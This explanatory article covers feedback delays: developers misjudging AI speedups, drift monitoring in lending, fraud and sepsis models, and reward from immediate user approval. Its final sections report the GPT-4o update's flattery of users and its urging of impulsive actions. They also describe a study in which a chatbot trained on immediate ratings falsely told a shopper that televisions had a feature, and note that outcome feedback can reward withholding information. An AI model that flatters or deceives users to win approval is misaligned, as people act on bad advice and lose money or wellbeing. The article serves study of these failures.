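The same group suggests a reason in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026). AI made no overall difference to how long tasks took, but people rated the work 0.6 points easier on a seven-point scale. They may have mistaken less effort for less time. The developers in METR's trial gave mixed reports about effort, but 69% kept using Cursor afterward. That could be a sensible choice if it made their work more pleasant, even if it slowed them down.

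People don't always overestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which programmers built a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were 56% faster but guessed about 35%. The confidence interval for the measured speedup was 21% to 89%, so their guess may have been right. The guesses in the two trials differ by only 15 points, although the measured effects differ by 75. Perhaps people give a moderately optimistic answer whatever effect AI has, but two trials with such different tasks are weak evidence for this.

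Other studies comparing developers' beliefs with records don't use random assignment. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of surveyed developers said AI had made them more productive. Editor logs show that AI users' typing increased by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. This is consistent with the survey, but the amount people type doesn't measure how much they get done. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, finds more neutral and negative results in objective measurements than in people's own impressions.

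Some of AI's drawbacks also appear later and affect other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster. These data don't establish that AI caused the increase, but if it did, a developer who judges AI by how soon she finishes her own part will overestimate its benefit to the team. Faster feedback about the bugs would then help her.

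### The second experiment

In August 2025 METR began another experiment, in which 57 developers used newer tools on more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time than the experiment measured, because the experiment left out many of the people and tasks that would benefit most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

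Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose nine of a developer's tasks take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. Doing all ten takes 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47%. If she withholds the tenth task, the measured saving is zero. This is another case of selective feedback, like that of the employer who never sees how rejected applicants would have done.

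METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers let AI agents work on one task while they did another, so they had trouble telling how long each had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. The comparison will become even harder as fewer people are willing to work without AI.

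### People who knew about the gap

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and researchers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work, because they use it for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest of her work. The same work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so she can truthfully say she is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, her week's work is worth little more than it would have been without AI.

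Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That is close to what the trial's participants had believed. They thought AI cut the time they took by 20%, which means working 1.25 times as fast. The trial's result had been public for more than six months, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded most respondents that AI was useless to *them* in early 2025. They could be right, because they did different work and the question was about value rather than speed. The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI.

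METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR thinks, without much confidence, that knowing about the earlier gap made their estimates more accurate. But it also suggests that the staff may have overcorrected, or that they may do different work or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI.

Nobody measured how much AI helped METR's staff, so a lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. The staff knew from the trial that people can greatly overestimate the benefit, but not how large the benefit was in their own jobs a year later. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experts knew about other people's overconfidence and ended up underconfident. METR's staff could likewise have underestimated the benefit, particularly if they relied on a result from much weaker tools. The trial's participants did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, but METR didn't publish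 the comparison until July, after AI developers had released better models.

METR could test whether the staff had learned to judge AI's benefit or had only become more cautious. It could ask them and other programmers to estimate how much time AI would save on a variety of tasks, then randomly assign which tasks to do with AI. If the staff had only become more cautious, their estimates would be lower than the other programmers' on all tasks, including those where AI saved a lot of time. If they had learned to judge the benefit, their estimates would be closer to the measured savings, whether those were large or small.

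## Risk models whose true outcomes arrive months later

A bank that uses a model to predict loan defaults will eventually find out whether each borrower repaid, but it may have to wait a year. In the meantime, it keeps lending on predictions it can't yet check. This differs from the problem facing a programmer who works with AI, who learns at once how long a job took but can't see how long it would have taken without AI.

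Risk models estimate the probability that a borrower will default, that a card payment is fraudulent or that a patient will fall ill. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes how long the true outcomes usually take to arrive. Card fraud comes to light after days or weeks, when customers report charges they didn't make. Insurance claims and some medical outcomes take months or years. Loan defaults are slow to appear partly because lenders often don't call a missed payment a default until it is 90 days overdue.

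### How a calibrated model becomes overconfident

Suppose a lender's records show that 5% of borrowers with a certain income and level of debt default within a year. A model trained on those records gives similar applicants a 5% chance of default, which is accurate at first. Then rents go up, and the default rate among such borrowers rises to 8%. Their applications look the same as before, so the model still predicts 5%. That implies a 95% chance of repayment when only 92% repay, so the model is now overconfident about repayment by three percentage points.

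Engineers call this concept drift. P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome Y given the model's inputs X, has changed. In covariate drift, P(X), the mix of cases, changes instead, for example because the lender attracts more applicants with heavy debts. The model can stay calibrated if it already estimated those applicants' risk correctly.

Suppose the lender issues 1,000 loans at the start of each month, all with a predicted default rate of 5%, and the true rate rises to 8% in January. The model predicts 50 defaults among January's loans, but 80 occur. If borrowers default independently, the predicted number of defaults has a standard deviation of about seven (√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9). The excess of 30 is over four standard deviations, so one month's loans are enough to reveal the error.

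But it takes a full year for all the defaults on January's loans to occur. By then the lender has issued about 12,000 loans using the wrong default probability and can expect about 360 more defaults than it planned for. Nearly all of the lender's wait comes from the delay in outcomes, whereas the forecaster who made only ten forecasts a year would have waited years even with instant outcomes.

The lender can notice the problem sooner if it knows when defaults usually happen. Suppose they are spread evenly over months four to twelve of a loan. By the end of June, the loans issued since January should have produced 33 defaults, but 53 have happened. That excess is about three and a half standard deviations, so the lender can detect it in half the time. Solozobov calls this approach outcome-maturity modelling.

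It relies on the timing of defaults staying the same. If the true rate were still 5%, but defaults now came in months four to nine, the lender would count 50 by the end of June. It would count 53 if the rate had risen to 8%, so it could hardly tell the two cases apart. A recession could plausibly change both the number of defaults and their timing.

Bad predictions can continue after an institution spots the error. Solozobov points out that regulated institutions must test and validate a replacement model before using it, which adds a further delay.

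### The same detector with later labels

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, gave one detector its labels after four different delays. They trained a model to predict, from answers to a survey about mental health in the technology industry, whether respondents had sought treatment. They also built a simulator that generates artificial respondents with much the same statistical patterns as the real ones.

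In the survey, people whose mental health interfered with their work were much more likely to have sought treatment. Lafrance and colleagues weakened this link by 50% over 20 steps to simulate people starting to look after themselves instead of seeing a professional. They did not change the other answers. The model's precision, the share of people it flagged who had sought treatment, fell from 78% to 69%.

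The detector raised an alarm whenever precision was more than five points below its starting value. Each step covered 500 people, which at an assumed 300 people a day takes about 1.7 days. The last column below extends the timeline past the end of the simulation:

| Labels arrive | First alarm within 20 steps | Day of first alarm, if the simulation had continued |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Step 6 | 10 |
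| After a week | Step 10 | 17 |
| After a month | None | 40 |
| After a year | None | 375 |

A detector that gets its labels a month late is just as sensitive, but it raises its alarms a month late. In that month the model makes another 9,000 predictions, or about 110,000 if the labels take a year. Lafrance and colleagues emphasise that the detector never raised an alarm with a month's delay, but the simulation covered only 33 days.

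The detector also triggers rather easily. The model flagged about 280 people at each step, so chance alone would produce a five-point fall roughly one time in 13. After the first alarm at step 6, precision recovered enough that there were no alarms at the next three steps. A lender or hospital would probably want more evidence before it withdrew a model, which would lengthen all four waits.

Although precision is different from calibration, the model in this simulation must have become more overconfident. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, while its inputs, and therefore the probabilities it gave, hardly changed.

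### Charting calibration as labels arrive

Once labels arrive, the lender can monitor calibration directly with the running statistic that Franck and colleagues propose, which they call a calibration CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"). The user first decides what kind of miscalibration to look for. Suppose the lender wants to know if loans it considers 5% risky are really 8% risky. For each settled loan it calculates

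W = ln(probability of this outcome if the risk is 8% ÷ probability if it is 5%)

and updates the running total:

new S = max(0, old S + W)

A default adds ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.47 to the total, and a repayment subtracts 0.032. If 5% of borrowers default, 1,000 loans would lower the total by seven on average, but it can't go below zero, so it stays low. If 8% default, 1,000 loans add about eight on average, so a lender with an alarm limit of 5 would need roughly 600 settled loans to detect the change. Franck and colleagues set their limits by simulating calibrated outcomes, so that the chance of a false alarm stays constant over time.

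The chart is reliable only if the settled cases are a fair sample, so censoring is a problem here again. After six months, 1,000 perfectly calibrated loans will have produced about 17 defaults but no confirmed repayments. If the lender enters those defaults as they happen, they add eight to the chart's total and set off a false alarm. To avoid this, the lender has to wait until all the loans made in a given month are a year old, or adjust the predictions for each loan's age.

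Franck and colleagues tested the chart on a neural network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. They trained the network without pictures of birds or planes, adjusted its probabilities until they were calibrated, and then showed it new pictures one at a time. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 pictures. From picture 3,501 on, half were of birds or planes, and the chart raised an alarm at picture 3,533.

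The alarm came after only 33 pictures, but Franck and colleagues knew the correct label for each one immediately. If every label had arrived 1,000 pictures late, the alarm would have come at about picture 4,533. The user also has to look for the right kind of error, since two of the four charts set up to find different kinds of miscalibration did not detect this one.

Franck and colleagues advise finding the cause of an alarm before adjusting the probabilities again. A lender that simply raises its 5% estimate to 8% may be wrong again in a few months if rents are still rising. If outcomes take a year to arrive, the lender would also be adjusting to last year's borrowers.

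People who keep checking a record will eventually see an alarming run of bad results by chance. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, deal with this by imagining a gambler who bets that a system makes more mistakes than it should. For the loans, the gambler might start with $1 and multiply his money by 1.6 after each default and by 0.9684 after each repayment. If the true risk is 5%, he gains nothing on average, and the chance that he ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often the lender looks. After 1,000 loans, he would have about $3,200 if 80 had defaulted and about a tenth of a cent if 50 had.

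In this example, if the model is calibrated for a long time before it goes wrong, a gambler who makes fixed bets will have lost nearly everything and will need a long run of excess defaults to recover. Dubey and Huo therefore let the size of the bet depend on past outcomes. They tested their method by replaying a language model's answers to exam questions. It raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. However, the method can only use questions for which somebody eventually supplies the right answer.

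### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy before any labels arrive. The simplest takes the probability the model gives to its chosen answer in each new case and averages them:

estimated accuracy = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_M) / M

where qᵢ is the model's confidence in case i and M is the number of cases. If a calibrated model is 90% sure of half its answers and 70% sure of the rest, it should get 80% right.

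Neural networks tend to be overconfident from the start, so this average is usually too optimistic. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct the confidence before averaging it, using older cases with known labels. One version divides the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the network's probabilities less extreme. They choose the temperature that makes estimated accuracy match true accuracy on the labelled cases.

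Li and colleagues also choose a separate temperature for each possible answer. A network trained mostly on healthy patients tends to be overconfident when it predicts "healthy" and underconfident when it predicts a disease, and a single temperature can't correct both. They tested their method on six tasks in 6,572 settings, which included changes such as images from different equipment. The method reduced the error of the accuracy estimates by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by over half on tasks where the model marks out parts of an image, such as a brain lesion.

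These corrections assume that confidence will match accuracy on new cases as well as it did on old ones. That assumption can be reasonable when only the mix of cases changes. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a 2% risk of default and half have an 8% risk, for an average of 5%. If the riskier group grows to 80% of applicants, a calibrated model's average prediction rises to 6.8%. The lender learns about the higher default rate immediately, a year before the labels could confirm it.

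Under concept drift the same method can fail completely. The estimate is the model's average confidence, so its error is

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = average confidence − true accuracy

The error in the estimated accuracy equals the model's overconfidence, which is what the lender wants to find out. When the true default rate rises to 8% and applications look the same as before, the model remains 95% confident and the estimated accuracy remains 95%, but true accuracy is 92%.

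A variant called difference of confidences starts from the accuracy measured on the old labelled cases and subtracts any later fall in average confidence. This corrects for initial overconfidence but not for any that develops later. Solozobov makes the same criticism of confidence-based performance estimation, a popular method from the software company NannyML. The method depends on calibration, which concept drift destroys.

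In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) try to estimate a model's accuracy without relying on its confidence. They match each new case to similar cases from the previous period, match those to cases from the period before that, and continue back to the original labelled data, whose labels they use to guess the new ones. When they slowly rotated two groups of data points, their estimates followed the decline in the model's accuracy, while the confidence-based methods did not properly detect it.

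This method assumes that similar cases in consecutive periods have similar outcomes. Taken literally, this means an identical applicant is as likely to default next month as this month, which is false under concept drift. Small errors can also add up, because the guaranteed limit on the method's error grows with every period.

Koebler and colleagues propose a sensible response to the growing uncertainty. When it passes a threshold, their method requests the true labels of the cases where its uncertainty is highest. This works for old photographs, which a person can label the same day, but a lender can't pay to learn now whether a new borrower will default next spring.

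### Watching inputs and other early signals

Many banks instead check whether their applicants, or the scores their model gives them, have changed. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides cases into groups, such as bands of predicted risk, and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the share of cases in group i now and bᵢ was its share in an earlier reference period. By convention, a value above 0.2 indicates a significant shift.

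The example of the lender with two groups of applicants shows how this can mislead in both directions. In one scenario, the applicants stay the same but their average default rate rises from 5% to 8%. In the other, the riskier group grows to 80% of applicants and the model's predictions are right for all of them.

| Method | Same applicants, more defaults | Riskier applicants, model still calibrated |
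|---|---|---|
| Calibration chart | Alarm, once labels arrive | No alarm, apart from chance |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | 95% (really 92%) | 93.2% (correct) |
| PSI | 0, no alarm | 0.42, alarm |

The PSI triggers an alarm for the calibrated model but not for the overconfident one. The alarm may still be useful, since the lender may want to know that its applicants have become riskier, but it may also lead the lender to retrain a model that was working well.

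Without outcome labels, a monitor can use only the inputs and what the model computes from them, so it can't detect a change that affects only the outcomes, however sophisticated the analysis. If the new inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones, everything the monitor calculates will also be distributed as before, even if the outcomes have changed.

In the simulated survey, Lafrance and colleagues tried several input monitors while the model deteriorated. One compared the distribution of each of 22 answers with the original and raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 points they checked. Some of those alarms came while the link was nearly at full strength, and their frequency didn't track the model's deterioration. With 22 answers to check, at least one will often look unusual by chance. Another monitor, which looked for unusual combinations of answers, never raised an alarm.

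Solozobov ran a similar test on 590,540 real online purchases made over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then altered later data in known ways and hid the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. His monitor combined changes in the model's inputs, scores and confidence. It detected every period in which he had altered the inputs but missed the changes that affected only which purchases were fraudulent.

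This gap is especially worrying for fraud, because fraudsters can learn to make their purchases look ordinary. A bank could see stable inputs, stable scores and high model confidence even after criminals have worked out how to evade the model.

Comparing several models may reveal problems that a single model would not. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, generate many slightly different versions of a model. They measure how often the version that disagrees most with the main one does so on familiar data, then raise an alarm if disagreement on new data is unusually high. If several models fit the old cases equally well but disagree about the new ones, the old cases probably don't determine what to predict for the new ones.

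How often the monitor detected the model's decline depended heavily on the data. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, it succeeded 99% of the time on 50 tissue images from a different hospital. On heart-disease records, it succeeded 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and these rates varied widely when the researchers repeated the experiment.

Nguyen and colleagues also predicted which hospital patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on patients before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and the monitor rarely raised an alarm. A model trained only on patients aged 18 to 52 did much worse as the researchers added older patients, and the monitor detected the decline. The monitor worked well in both cases, but a hospital can check these predictions against actual deaths after two weeks, so the monitor saves less time here than it could on a one-year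 loan. The older patients also had different characteristics from the younger ones. If the same patients had simply become more likely to die, the versions of the model would have agreed with one another as much as before.

To help with this, a bank can watch for signals from outside the model, such as complaints, missed first payments or cases in which its staff overrule the model. These proxies can reflect changes in outcomes, much as user approval is supposed to reflect the quality of a chatbot's answers, but they also have other causes. Complaints may rise because the bank has changed its fees, and staff may overrule the model more often because new hires are cautious.

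A developer can also look for weak points before a model goes into use. Lafrance and colleagues found that their model's precision fell below 70% once the link between work problems and treatment had weakened by about a third (uncertainty range 21% to 44%). Weakening the links for four other important answers by up to half did not push precision below 70%. A stress test like this can show the developer which relationship to check with a small survey or an early sample of labels, but it can't detect when that relationship has changed.

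### The Epic sepsis model

Doctors learn whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, much sooner than banks learn whether a borrower has defaulted. Yet hundreds of US hospitals were using a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of patient-record software, before independent researchers published a thorough evaluation of it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from late 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but sepsis developed in only 12% of those, and the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

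Wong and colleagues also found that a patient with sepsis had received a higher score than one without it 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. These figures measure discrimination, but the researchers found that the model's calibration was poor as well.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. A better alert threshold could have changed the number of false alarms, but the 63% doesn't depend on the threshold. A more serious complication is that sepsis has several competing definitions, and Epic used a different one from Wong and colleagues. Some of the gap may therefore come from different labels. The evaluation also can't show whether the model had become worse over time or had never suited Michigan's patients.

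Feedback delay explains little of why the problem took so long to find, because the labels were available within days or weeks of each stay. But no one had publicly compared the model's predictions with outcomes, which was harder to do because the model was proprietary.

During the pandemic, hospitals had an early warning sign that didn't depend on labels. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021), Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020. The alert count couldn't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong, since many COVID patients were gravely ill.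 But staff could tell from it that the model was in unfamiliar conditions and that they couldn't keep up with its alerts.

In 2022 Epic revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) examined the original version using about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. Without the predictions made after clinicians had already recognised the illness, the model did about as well as chance. Part of its apparent skill seems to have come from data that clinicians create when they suspect sepsis, such as test orders. A model that relies on such data can score well without giving a useful warning.

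### When an alert changes the outcome

If an alert prompts a doctor to treat a patient in time, the illness that the model predicted may never happen, which makes it hard to check whether the prediction was right.

Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of a dangerous complication, and that treatment after an alert halves the real risk:

| Stated risk | Real risk without treatment | Share who fall ill after the alert | How the model appears |
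|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 15% | Much too pessimistic |
| 30% | 60% | 30% | Perfectly calibrated |

The calibrated model appears to overestimate risk because its alerts led doctors to treat patients early, which reduced the share who fell ill from 30% to 15%. A model that predicted 15% would appear accurate, even though it underestimates the risk without early treatment by half. If the hospital retrains the calibrated model on the 15% rate, the new version may stop issuing alerts for these patients. Doctors would then stop treating them early, and the illness rate would return to 30%.

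Alerts can also increase the number of recorded sepsis cases. Many definitions of sepsis require evidence that a doctor suspected an infection, such as a blood test and a prescription for antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case even if the alert was wrong, which can make the model look more accurate than it is.

A hospital can test a new model fairly at the start by running it silently for a while, recording its predictions without anyone acting on them. This doesn't show how the model performs two years later. For that, the hospital could withhold a random tenth of alerts and see what happens to those patients, but this becomes hard to justify if the alerts save lives. Without withholding any alerts, it could instead compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be about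 equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes would show the alert's effect, though only for patients near the threshold.

When lenders cut the credit limit of a customer whose risk score has risen, or banks block a suspicious payment, they can't observe what would have happened if they hadn't intervened. Getting the labels sooner would not solve this problem.

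## A chat assistant judged by immediate approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because ChatGPT had started to flatter people and agree with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, and they liked it. OpenAI was relying on an early signal, as a bank does when it watches for missed payments. But a missed payment is always bad news for a lender, while users may approve of an answer because it flatters them.

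### The GPT-4o update

Just after the withdrawal, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On 2 May it published a longer account of the training and testing, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI finishes training such a model with reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if they score well on several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed, so we can't attribute the whole episode to the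 user ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Users were more likely to come back daily to the winning version, which staff called HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times.

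The staff who try out each new model by hand were less happy, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary of the Times report, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the testers did find HH too sycophantic. They either had a vague worry that was easy to discount, if OpenAI is right, or had identified the problem and were overruled by managers, if the Times is. In both versions, OpenAI had a warning and gave more weight to users' approval.

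| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about a day |

OpenAI was able to notice this error within three days because flattery is visible in the answer itself. Someone who is told that a silly idea is brilliant can see that something is wrong without trying the idea.

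Other harms take longer to appear. OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the damage from these depends on what the user does next. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' own posts, includes one by a person who was convinced by ChatGPT's praise that a project would succeed, but later quit and felt foolish for trusting it. A thumbs-up given in the first week of that project would have counted in the model's favour.

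OpenAI was also slower to deal with sycophancy than the table suggests. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the Times report, describes how Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails in March from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from March and, as The Decoder notes, was also sycophantic. OpenAI quickly noticed the sudden decline, but it was comparing the update with a model that already had a milder form of the same fault.

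After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give its testers' impressions more weight and to consider letting volunteers try some updates early. These changes should catch more of the problems that are visible in an answer, but none involves asking users a month later how the advice turned out. In its first account, OpenAI did promise to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which comes closer. However, the users who kept coming back to HH were presumably satisfied too, so even long-term satisfaction may not show whether the advice was good.

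### Why people approve of bad advice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters usually judge an answer right after reading it. If the answer is advice, they have to guess how well it will work, and the answer itself can influence that guess.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a business plan that would earn him $50,000 if it succeeds and lose him $10,000 if it fails. Plans like this succeed 10% of the time, so he would lose $4,000 on average.

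| Answer | His chance of success, as he sees it | What he expects when he rates the answer | What he gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a brilliant plan" | 50% | $20,000 gain | $4,000 loss |
| "Plans like this usually fail" | 10% | Nothing, because he drops the plan | Nothing |

If a user rates a chatbot's answers about his plan by what he expects to happen, he will prefer the flattering one. Training on many such ratings rewards the chatbot for making its users overconfident. His thumbs-up is clear and arrives within seconds, but it reflects what he hopes will happen. The plan may take a year to fail, and by then the developer has already trained on his approval.

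### Rating the advice after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they give their rating. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They define a user's utility by what happens after the conversation ends at time k:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, θ stands for her preferences, and r is how good that moment is for her. The discount γ is below 1, so later moments count for less.

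The foresight value of a conversation is the utility the user expects, given what she believes when it ends. The hindsight value is the utility that a separate world model predicts for her. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making her more hopeful, but it can't raise the hindsight value that way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the information the world model uses to predict outcomes.

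Most of the experiments involve shopping. A customer's utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature she needs. If the product has the feature, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. In one example, she needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that two of them did. If she believes this and buys the cheaper of the two, she expects a utility of 1 and gets −1. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that none of them did, which left her with 0.

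The training had four steps:

1. A simulated customer, played by the language model Llama-3.1-70B, consults the chatbots of two online stores. They can see the full product details, but she can't.
2. She decides what to buy, if anything.
3. In hindsight training, the world model tells her whether her purchase has the feature she needs. Ordinary training leaves this step out.
4. She says which store served her better, and the training program makes the chatbot's answers more like the ones she preferred.

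Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons to train small open models from Meta. They tested the chatbots on simulated customers and on 200 people, whom they randomly assigned to one of the two kinds. The people rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
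|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: first rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, even though at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they needed. That percentage follows from the average utility of −0.71, because the lowest possible utility is −1 and only a wrong purchase scores below zero.

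The human ratings show how an A/B test can mislead. The first ratings differ by only 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. If the difference is real, a trial with about 6,200 people per chatbot would have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the developer would then choose the chatbot that served people worse. A larger trial would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. About 25 people per chatbot would be enough to pick the better one if they gave their ratings after the outcome.

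The human experiment is smaller than it looks, because it used only ten shopping scenarios and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. If twenty people face the same scenario, their responses are not twenty independent tests of a chatbot. The models were also small and are now old. A chatbot trained only on customer satisfaction is an extreme case, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of OpenAI's many reward signals.

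### Whether simulated outcomes are accurate enough

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's mistakes don't give the chatbot an incentive to deceive, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. That is a real advantage, but the ratings can still be wrong. Suppose business plans like the man's succeed 10% of the time, but the world model predicts 30%. It will then predict an average gain of $8,000, and hindsight training will reward the chatbot for wrongly encouraging him.

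The researchers tested a less accurate world model by replacing Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-2-7B, the much smaller model they were training. Average utility in the shopping task fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, compared with −0.71 for immediate ratings, so even a rough simulation was much better than none.

But shopping is an easy case, because whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled when the customer buys it, and the answer is in a table of product details. To simulate whether a business will survive or whether someone will regret leaving her husband, the world model has to make the kind of long-range forecast that experts find hard, and the developer can check the model's calibration only by waiting for real outcomes.

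A separate check tested whether the simulated customer reacts as real people do. In ten scenarios, 30 people each chose the store they preferred, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority every time. This is encouraging, but it would still happen 5% of the time if the true rate of agreement were 74%. The check also did not test whether the world model predicts consequences correctly.

The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in utility between two chatbots by at most

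γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst a single moment can be. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a simulation that stops after 30 days could miss up to 73% of the largest possible difference. One that runs for a year could miss at most 2.5%. The bound assumes that the simulated days are right, and those predictions are likely to get worse the further ahead they go.

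Even accurate feedback about an outcome can mislead if it covers only the option the user chose. In one test, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. She bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, so she had no reason to complain and never learned that she had overpaid by $180. This is another case of selective feedback, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge may reward a chatbot for withholding information. Showing the customer the details of all three products would fix the problem in this simulation.

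### Following users for weeks

Another approach is to wait and see how real users fare. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and friend-like. (Warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, though both can win quick approval.)

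In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage was down to four points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those developers use in training overestimate long-term approval. But the warmer versions were still ahead after a month, so waiting four weeks to collect the same ratings would have shown a smaller advantage for the same versions.

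Asking people about their lives revealed more than collecting repeated ratings did. The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended but produced no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics. After a month, those who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than the politics group. This difference did not appear in a separate group who had only one conversation, so a test of single conversations would have missed it.

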